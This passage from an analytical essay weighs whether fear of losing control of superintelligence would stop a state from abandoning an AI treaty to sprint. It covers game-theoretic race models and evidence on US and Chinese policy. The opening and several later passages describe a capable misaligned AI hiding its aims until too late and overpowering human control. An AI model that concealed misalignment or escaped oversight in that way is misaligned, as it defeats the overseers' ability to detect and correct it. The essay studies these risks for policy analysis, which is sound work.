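Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers could not keep learning from failures like this one and fixing them as they appeared. Kokotajlo replied that a very capable agent that realised it was misaligned might hide this until it was too late. If he is right, the failures people discover are a biased sample, because they exclude those of the systems best at hiding their aims.

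But the attack can also support a more hopeful view, because it exposed weak containment while the developer could still repair it. If AI systems improve gradually, there may be many more such warnings before any system could overpower people. A sprint weakens this hopeful view by shortening the time between a warning and the next, more capable system, and by giving leaders a reason to treat each warning as a fault to patch quickly.

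### Reasons to think the danger is smaller

Some people doubt that a sprint could move too quickly for its overseers to keep up. One commenter on Forethought's essay about Plan A argues that current language models learn deep new skills only when developers retrain them, which takes far longer than generating ideas. An AI system might think 100 times faster than a person and still have to wait for the next training run to master what it had discovered. If this learning took up half the time of a research project and could not be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's pace.

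Another commenter replied that present models may already be technically able to design a successor without this limitation. Kokotajlo adds that people have often predicted that deep learning was about to hit a wall, but each barrier they named fell within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining obstacle is how much data models need, but that this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, also defends the possibility of rapid self-improvement against recent philosophical critics.

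A long run of failed predictions is a reason to distrust the next one, but it doesn't prove that no limit exists. If the sceptics are right, a sprint would be safer because the state would have longer to test each system. It would also be less likely to win, since rivals would have longer to catch up or intervene.

Other optimists accept that progress may be rapid but expect developers to catch misalignment. A proposal on Anthropic's alignment research blog would have developers audit a system several times during training, using many methods each time. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the rough cause, rewind training as far as necessary, and try again until the system appeared well aligned or repeated failures forced them to change the plan. Developers would not need a complete theory of alignment, provided that the first dangerous systems left traces that auditors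 could find.

This is probably the best case for thinking loss of control is avoidable, and it depends heavily on time. Every rewind throws away training the developers have already done. A patient project could have time for several rewinds, but a state with a three-month lead might not have time for even one. Someone could therefore be optimistic about AI in general and still think a sprint would be dangerous.

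Some also doubt that a superintelligence would want to harm anyone. Some philosophers suggest that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover the correct moral values and follow them. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same values, and that a system might know what was right without acting on it. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the threat is probable, and it will not persuade a leader who finds the subject too speculative.

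### Why a sprint after a treaty might be different

Under Plan A, the number of AI chips keeps growing while governments restrict how developers use them. Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. A state that left the treaty after ten years would resume the race with more computing power than it had when it stopped. If the deal collapsed, it could turn that computing power to AI research almost at once.

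His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that began in 2033, after two tenfold increases, would be 25 times (5 × 5) as fast as one that began in 2030. One that began in 2040, after four tenfold increases, would be about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033, or as little as a day in 2040.

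The one-day figure is hard to believe. Another commenter on the essay objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time, however many chips are available. More computing power would not shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. If such steps made up only a tenth of the original year, the explosion would still take about seven weeks in 2033 and just over five weeks in 2040.

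But even a seven-week sprint would leave little time for safety work. If human reviewers spent two weeks on each new model, they could examine three before the sprint ended. In the time budget, U would shrink from months to weeks, but the lead would probably shrink too, so there might be no more time for safety. Plan A makes new algorithms public and lets China nearly catch up in computing power, so a rival that noticed the sprint could begin its own and finish soon afterwards.

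Forethought also worries about algorithms that are published but banned. Under Plan A, companies may study new methods but must publish them, and the countries in the deal then decide which are too dangerous to use. Over the years, this would build up a public library of powerful methods that nobody was allowed to run. A state that left the deal could start using all of them immediately, as could the growing number of other countries and companies with enough chips.

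The AI Futures Project's main answer to this risk is mutually assured compute destruction. Without it, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, racers might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If it worked, most of the computing power would be gone before the race resumed.

Forethought doubts that the other side could stop a sprint quickly enough. A delay of even a few days in detecting the sprint or destroying the data centres could be too long, and the sprinting state might have disabled the shutdown mechanisms in its chips or sent troops to protect its buildings. It could also copy its new models elsewhere before the attack and keep its head start. The other side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the sprinting state could soon rebuild. By that stage of the plan, destroying them would mean wrecking most of the physical economy.

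China would also have reason to hesitate, because destroying the data centres would reduce its computing power relative to the United States. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. The destruction would spare the chips held in storage, but these follow the old division of 80% to 8%, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. A Chinese government that expected the race to continue anyway might prefer to leave the data centres standing.

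Forethought suggests doing the opposite, at least at first, by stopping the production of AI chips and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less unused computing power for a sprint. But Forethought admits that capability gained through more computing power is probably safer, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot read. Better software would also be easier for secret projects to copy. The MIRI draft's ban on research would avoid the library of forbidden methods.

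People have also argued that a pause is dangerous because unused chips would make later progress sudden, so developers should keep going and let change come gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of If Anyone Builds It. They call racing ahead suicidal because alignment is so far from a solution. Forethought takes a more moderate position and wants a slowdown that leaves less to fuel sudden progress later.

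The extra computing power can add more to the danger if a sprint would have been less dangerous without it. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of causing extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could raise it a lot.

Years under a treaty could also make a later sprint safer. Researchers would have time to compare methods, learn from failures and publish what they found. Kokotajlo thinks a billion AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher but thinking 100 times as fast, might solve alignment within a few years if they were themselves aligned. A state that left the treaty after alignment was solved could use the solution in its own sprint, so it would fear the sprint less.

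Safety techniques would have to work at the speed of a sprint and with the methods it used. Under Plan A, most safety research would concern the systems the treaty allowed, which developers had chosen partly because people could follow their reasoning. A state in a hurry would be tempted to switch to the forbidden methods, which would give it the largest immediate gain. It would then rely on safety techniques developed for a different kind of system, with only weeks to find out whether they still worked.

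## How great must the danger be before leaving stops paying?

A government with only weeks to check whether its safety techniques still work might sprint anyway if it thought the prize was worth the risk. The level of danger above which it would do better to stay in the treaty depends on how good winning would be and how bad losing would be.

### Calculating the danger threshold

Put every outcome on one scale, with loss of control at 0. Let W be the value to the state of winning a decisive advantage, F the value of a sprint that fails to win but stays under control, and S the value of staying in the treaty. (S no longer stands for months of safety work.) Let p be the probability of loss of control, and q the state's chance of winning if control holds. Leaving is then worth

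(1 − p) × (qW + (1 − q)F),

and it pays only if this is more than S. That is true only when

p < 1 − S / (qW + (1 − q)F).

The right-hand side is the danger threshold.

Suppose winning the sprint is worth 1 (W), losing it is worth 0.2 (F), and the state has an even chance of winning. A sprint that stays under control is then worth 0.6 on average. If staying in the treaty is worth 0.5, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 17%. A leader who put the danger at 10% would leave, and one who put it at 25% would stay. A fairly modest danger is enough to deter the state here because the treaty gives it most of what it could expect from a controlled sprint.

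The value of staying must account for the treaty's own risks. If that risk were 15%, Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A, a treaty worth 0.59 when it went well would be worth only about 0.5 on average.

The threshold rises quickly with the chance of winning, and it is higher for a state that gets little from the treaty.

| Chance of winning | Value of a sprint that stays under control | Threshold if staying is worth 0.5 | Threshold if staying is worth 0.3 |
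|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | leaving never pays | 25% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 17% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.80 | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 46% | 67% |

A leader as worried as Kokotajlo, who puts the danger of a race at more than 50%, would stay in every case where the treaty is worth 0.5. A leader who put the danger at 10% would leave in all of them except the one with a 25% chance of winning.

Setting F at 0.2 also assumes that this leader sees falling short as much closer to everyone's death than to victory. Another leader might think that survival is nearly all that matters, and put a failed sprint at 0.9 and staying at 0.94. A sprint that stayed under control would then be worth 0.95, and the threshold would be about 1%. So a leader who thinks extinction is far worse than coming second does not need to be especially pessimistic about AI to stay in the treaty.

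### When the rival is expected to leave

All of this assumes that the treaty survives if the state stays. If the state expects its rival to leave anyway, staying means that the rival sprints alone. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of losing control, and that otherwise the state ends up as badly off as if it had sprinted and lost the race. Staying is then worth 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the threshold rises to 1 − 0.14/0.6, or about 77%.

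The danger is as great as before, but the state can no longer avoid it by staying in the treaty. It already faces a 30% chance of catastrophe from its rival's sprint. If it joins in, p becomes the chance that either side loses control, and joining is the better choice even if that chance is 70%. A leader would accept a 40-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe for an even chance of winning.

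If joining the race added no danger, p would not affect the state's choice. Both options would carry the same risk of catastrophe, so the state would compare 0.6 with 0.2 and sprint, even if it thought catastrophe was 99% likely. A shared danger therefore deters less than a private one once a state expects its rival to race, because the state can no longer escape the danger by holding back.

In practice, a second sprint would probably add some danger, if only because each side would have less time for safety work. How much this deters a state depends on how it views defeat. For the leader who valued a failed sprint at 0.9, staying while the rival sprints is worth 0.63, and the threshold is about 34%. The danger is already 30%, so this leader would join the race only if doing so added less than about four percentage points.

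A state will rarely be certain what its rival will do. This case uses the original values and assumes that the state has the same chance of winning and faces the same danger whether or not its rival leaves. How confident must the state be that its rival will stay before it stays too?

| Probability of loss of control if the state leaves | Value of leaving | Confidence in the rival needed to stay |
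|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | the state leaves regardless |
| 20% | 0.48 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 44% |
| 70% | 0.18 | 11% |
| 80% | 0.12 | the state stays regardless |

When the danger is between about 17% and 77%, the state wants to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both sides like mutual restraint best, but each would rather race than be the only one holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A treaty can survive a trust dilemma if its members trust each other enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties for leaving or some other change to its members' incentives.

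### The Manhattan Trap

The calculation treats the chance of winning and the danger as separate numbers, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that whatever makes a decisive win possible also makes control harder. They argue against the proposal that the United States should race to superintelligence, much as it raced to build the atomic bomb. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that, if they are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

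A new weapon gives a state a decisive advantage only if nobody else has anything comparable. If AI improved gradually, rivals could build similar systems or attack the leading project before it finished. The winner's AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of all other militaries and advanced AI systems. It would then be hardest to control, because safety work would have almost no time to keep up. Losing control would also do the most harm, since the system could overpower the world's militaries.

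Suppose fast progress gives a state a 90% chance of winning and a 60% risk of losing control, while slow progress gives it a 10% chance of winning and a 5% risk. With the values used above, leaving is worth about 0.37 if progress is fast and 0.27 if it is slow. Staying is worth 0.5, so the state should stay either way. But if the risk under fast progress were only 25%, leaving would be worth 0.69 and the state should leave. Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument gives good reason to expect the prize and the danger to rise together, but it can't show that the danger rises enough to cancel the prize.

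They add two other dangers. One is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project first. They think a state could avoid such an attack only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far its project had got, or thought they had a good enough chance of winning themselves. In the last case, the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. A state that had openly left an AI treaty could hardly expect its rivals not to understand, so it would have to rely on secrecy about its progress or on a close race.

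The other danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could dominate their own country as well as its rivals. An American project might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. For most citizens, this lowers the value of winning. But the people deciding whether to leave the treaty might be the ones who would hold that power, and some of them might value winning more for that reason.

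Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. They therefore argue that a treaty between rational states could work with far from perfect verification and would probably not need enforcement.

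This optimism depends on mutual restraint being worth ten times as much as a mutual race. In the table above, a state that saw a 30% danger needed to be 78% confident in its rival, which is a much harder standard for inspectors to meet. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state races despite a serious danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that puts its own survival first would build superintelligence, because it would rather face the 10% risk than the 20% one.

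The same example shows how a treaty could help. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, the American government would no longer accept a 10% danger from its own sprint. It would stay in the treaty both because sprinting was dangerous and because it had good reason to think China was not sprinting. If it lost confidence in the inspections, the same 10% danger might not stop it from leaving.

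### How much of the work the danger does

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum largely agree with Katzke and Futerman, but they reach the trust dilemma in stages, starting with the race as its supporters see it and revising the payoffs after each part of their argument.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Lone racer | Lone non-racer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view of the race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
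| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They mean the numbers only as rankings, so the size of each change doesn't matter. After they add the danger, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gets 4 instead of 3 by racing alone. After they cast doubt on the prize, a lone racer does only as well as a state that cooperates. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they add the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of military escalation.

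The danger has so little effect here because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first subtract it only from the payoff when both sides race. A state that leaves a treaty while everyone else stays is racing alone, at least at first, and its sprint could go wrong too. If the danger had reduced the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, the game would have immediately become a trust dilemma. They count some of this danger at the next stage, where they point out that no state holds a decisive advantage if nobody controls the AI.

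Their other doubts about the prize concern the chance of winning it. An AI one step ahead may not be enough to dominate a rival. A state might need to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15, and they could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got there. If these doubts are right, the threshold falls. Cutting the chance of winning from 50% to 40% would lower the threshold from 17% to about 4%, even if nobody changed their view of loss of control.

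Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state can influence its rival, and racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. Likewise, a treaty member that quietly prepares to leave, in case another member does, gives the others a reason to prepare.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025), a finance scholar, reaches the opposite conclusion, that states will race however terrible the result might be. Tan models two players, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the AI is aligned, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is misaligned.

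Suppose the prize is worth 100, building the AI costs 10, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the AI has an even chance of being aligned. A player that deploys first can expect 50 − 500 − 10, or −460. A player that waits for its rival to deploy can expect −500. Deploying first is better by 40, even though both players would be far better off if neither deployed.

The harm from a catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so whether it is 1,000 or a million does not affect the choice to deploy first. In this example, a player will deploy first whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there race towards an outcome they expect to be worse than nothing.

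If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000, the suicide region would stretch from 20 to 2,020. Tan concludes that greater danger enlarges the region instead of deterring the race. The danger itself doesn't encourage racing, since players would still start to race at 20, but the region grows because more of those races would be terrible bets.

Tan's result depends on his assumption that if a player waits, the rival will deploy with the same chance of catastrophe. This is the extreme case described above, in which joining the race adds no danger. A treaty member whose rival is still complying has a different choice, because if it stays, perhaps nobody will deploy. Tan makes this distinction himself when he contrasts his model, which starts with the race already under way, with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race begins. In that earlier period, they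 found, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. The suicide region is therefore a good description of what might happen after a treaty collapses, but it gives little reason to think that the danger could not have held the treaty together.

Even during a race, the danger can deter players in Tan's model, because they gain nothing from building a misaligned AI. In the example, the expected prize falls below the cost of building the AI once the probability of catastrophe passes 90%, so neither player would want to go first. This is a very high threshold, but a leader who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence would put the probability above it.

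The cancellation also fails if one side is more careful than the other. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 50% chance. This gives it an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. That reason grows with the size of the catastrophe, so fear of AI would make this state race harder.

But if the state has skipped its safety work, it might give its own AI only a 40% chance. Deploying first would then be worth −570, against −500 for letting the rival go first, so the state should hold back. A state that left a treaty with a short lead could well be in this position. But to hold back, its leaders would have to admit that they were the more reckless side, and governments seldom think this of themselves.

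Tan thinks monitoring would calm the early part of a race. A leading state that could see its rival was years behind would have no need to hurry and could weigh the danger properly. Near the end, monitoring might have the opposite effect, because a state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize, since a state that is guaranteed part of it has less to fear from coming second. In the example above, his formula requires the loser to get just under half of the prize. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce such a promise against a state with a decisive advantage.

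### Leaders and laggards

A state's threshold also depends on the size of its lead and what it knows about that lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race between teams of unequal capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to build safe AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success no better than disaster.

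Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. The leader would like to be careful, but if its safety level is higher than the gap divided by the enmity, the laggard will prefer to cut its own safety level and overtake rather than let the leader win. At an enmity of 0.8, which corresponds to the F of 0.2 used earlier, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster 75% of the time. At an enmity of 0.4, that limit would be 0.5. If the teams were equally capable, it would be zero.

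Extra teams can increase the danger, partly because they tend to shrink the best team's lead over the second best. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, that lead averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. *Racing to the precipice* reports that extra teams and more enmity between them do the most harm when taking risks matters more than skill.

The model's most surprising result is that the danger increases when teams know more about each other. A team that can see exactly how far behind it is knows how much safety it must give up to win. This is a problem for an AI treaty, because inspections that reassure members about compliance also let a state that is considering a sprint learn how large its lead is. But the teams in the model are already racing and cannot stop. The model therefore shows how the information might be misused after a state leaves the treaty,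 and it leaves out the main benefit of inspections, which is that they help members trust each other enough not to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give states that option. Two states, one ahead of the other, each decide whether to race or to pause. The authors fix the chance of catastrophe in a race at 15% and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. Each state has one threshold for when its rival pauses and another for when its rival races, much like the 17% and 77% in the earlier example. Four situations can result:

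- If the catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause, whatever the other does.
- If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- In between, they may face a trust dilemma, in which both will pause only if each expects the other to.
- Sometimes the state in front pauses while the one behind races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last case matters for a treaty because the weaker member may be the most likely to leave. A state with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind and has a lot to lose, while a state that is behind may see the leader's restraint as its only chance to catch up.

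Roussel and colleagues also find that pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, and when states are less sure whether anyone can build superintelligence. A breakthrough that proved superintelligence was possible could therefore weaken a treaty even if nobody learned anything new about the danger.

If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, the catastrophe may have to be very bad to deter a state from racing. Consider a state that is sure to win if nothing goes wrong and expects no benefit from pausing. It should race unless it thinks catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good (0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7). Most people would think human extinction is far worse than that, but a leader who pictured loss of control as a severe but recoverable accident might not think it was bad enough. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently seems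 limited. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### A race that can slow down and start again

Most of these models reduce the race to a single choice. A real treaty would last for years, and its members could watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this kind of contest to find when profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without government intervention.

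At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1. There is no danger while safety research keeps up with the more advanced firm's AI. When that AI is ahead, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster in each unit of time, which can rise as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even after a pause, the existing AI remains dangerous until safety research catches up with it.

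In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. They compare racing with "pacing", in which the firms advance together no faster than safety research. They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. For a race that starts level with safety research, this is the constant hazard that would be exactly as costly as the actual, changing hazard. The firms' behaviour depends on where the effective hazard lies relative to two cutoffs.

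| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into | Range when g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only | below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | pacing only | above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, pacing isn't worth it even when both firms do it. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is greater than this, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

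In Fudenberg and Koh's example with g = 1/2, the effective hazard is 0.9, so the firms could settle into either pacing or racing. When they start level with each other and with safety research, each firm's future is worth 0.4 per unit of its initial profit if they pace forever and about 0.345 if they race forever. But a firm that is slightly ahead may expect its rival to race whatever happens. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore keeps racing, even though both firms would be better off if they could agree to slow down.

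A constant hazard of 0.9 would mean about a 59% chance of disaster in each unit of time. The cutoffs are this high in the example because each extra unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profits more than sevenfold. Nobody has measured these quantities for real firms or states, so the example cannot show how much danger would keep a government in a treaty.

The model is more useful for showing what makes restraint easier. Faster safety research favours pacing, because a firm then gives up less by keeping to a safe speed. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps, because the hazard can be much greater later in a race than at the start. A leader who cared mainly about the next election would give little weight to those later dangers.

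If firms' AI is already far ahead of safety research, they would have to pause for a long time. They would lose growth and still face the hazard from existing systems, so past a certain point they prefer to keep racing. A treaty signed after AI has become very dangerous might therefore be harder to keep than one signed earlier.

### The effect of detection lag

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its newest AI for a fixed lag before deploying it. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe speed gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. If g is 1/2 and the lag is six months, the racing firm gets three months ahead before its rival can respond.

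If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length. In between, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the values from the example, but a constant hazard of 0.9 as soon as AI gets ahead of safety research, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum is about 0.09. If one unit were a year, the firms would need to detect cheating within about seven months at the higher hazard and about a month at the lower one.

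When the danger is above the upper cutoff, a lag in detection does no harm because the danger alone is enough to deter a firm from racing. Between the cutoffs, a firm holds back partly because its rival would start racing too once it found out, and a long lag weakens that threat. A treaty whose members saw only a moderate danger would therefore need much faster detection than one whose members saw an extreme danger.

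In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness makes cheating less attractive because firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in that older model choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to what they see. An AI treaty would give its members time to respond, at least until one of them got close to a decisive advantage.

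That exception limits how far the model applies to a sprint. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about the profits they would lose in a disaster. A government would presumably also care about its citizens' lives, so the model underestimates how likely governments are to show restraint.

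It is probably also too optimistic because no one in it ever wins outright. A firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can keep racing. A state that leaves an AI treaty, by contrast, hopes to make its rivals unable to respond. If it expected to succeed before they caught up, the threat of a renewed race would hardly deter it. Its only reasons to stay would then be the danger of its own sprint and the risk of being attacked before finishing it.

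## Do decision-makers in Washington and Beijing believe the danger?

The danger of a sprint can hold leaders back only if they believe in it, and that takes four separate beliefs. They must think that:

1. people could lose control of a very capable AI system;
2. their own hurried project would run that risk;
3. the risk is worse than falling behind;
4. their rival thinks the same.

Leaders can hold some of these beliefs without the others. If they think loss of control is impossible, a sprint looks like any other arms programme. If they think it is possible but trust their own engineers to prevent it, they will mainly fear the rival's AI, which gives them a reason to hurry. Leaders who expect their own project to be dangerous may still go ahead if they think defeat would be worse. Even leaders who fear a sprint more than defeat may leave the treaty if they expect their rival to leave first.

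Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AI, regardless of what it can actually do. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He worries that a government might attack a rival out of fear of an AI weapon that could never work. A government could also make the opposite mistake and sprint because it did not believe in a real danger.

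### Why actions count for more than speeches

A government that feared losing control of AI would probably say that AI must stay under human control. Many unworried governments would say so too, because saying it requires nothing of them and hardly anyone would object.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is worried. If 90% of worried governments would make a statement of concern, and 80% of unworried ones would too, hearing one should raise the observer's estimate to only 53%. Suppose instead that the government halts its most advanced AI project for three months. If 40% of worried governments would do that, but only 5% of unworried ones, the estimate should rise from 50% to 89%.

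These percentages are invented, but they show why binding rules and spending are better evidence than speeches. Even rules and spending can mislead, because governments adopt them for many reasons. Advice from people outside government is weaker evidence still, since it shows at most what officials may have heard.

### What Washington has paid for

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

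Washington issued these rules three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and was evidently willing to risk retaliation to keep its lead. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China also had an obvious way to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told an interviewer that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

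The chip rules are weaker evidence of whether the administration fears loss of control. A government that was very afraid of it might impose the same rules, because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a 2024 essay, arguing that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues, who discuss the essay, doubt that the Trump administration has any such plan. They write that it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

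Politics may also have influenced the rules, which followed a security scandal at Nvidia that had exposed divisions within the administration. And Washington has not always put the race first. Rendall and colleagues point out that it had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought a few months' lead would be decisive would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

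A different government order came closer to restraining an American project. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. The order reportedly followed a demonstration by Amazon researchers that users could get around the models' safeguards. So Washington will impose real costs on a leading American company when it thinks an AI model is dangerous, but the danger in this case was that people would misuse the model. An administration could take that danger very seriously and still assume that a model in its own hands would follow instructions.

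Staffing decisions, however, are weak evidence that Washington does not believe the danger. Early in 2025, the administration set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees. According to press coverage that Rendall and colleagues cite, these included most of the government's AI staff, among them people working on AI safety. The cuts were government-wide, so they were not a judgement about AI. Still, an administration that feared losing control of AI would presumably have exempted the few officials whose job was to prevent it.

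### What American leaders say

The Trump administration's early statements were dismissive of the danger. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Dodge and Hochberg treat the speech as the moment the administration changed course.

In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies, Trump was unmoved by the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States would go on leading China and everyone else. They also cite a New York Times report of 14 September in which he said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. When he and Xi agreed later that month to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails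 because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

That last remark is the most useful, because Trump was comparing safety measures with the American lead and chose the lead. He did not say how dangerous he thought AI was. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said "we have to be careful". In the same remarks, he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it. He seems to accept that AI carries some danger, but he did not say whether he meant hackers, lost jobs or machines that escape human control.

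Trump administration officials say "super intelligence", or SI, when they mean AI of any kind, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". An official who talks about the risks of SI may therefore be thinking of a chatbot or a targeting system.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is weak evidence of what Trump believes, because a seriously worried president might start with a voluntary accord to act quickly, and an unworried one might choose it to quiet critics without slowing anyone down.

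Bessent has been more specific. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected American and Chinese officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". Ten days later, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

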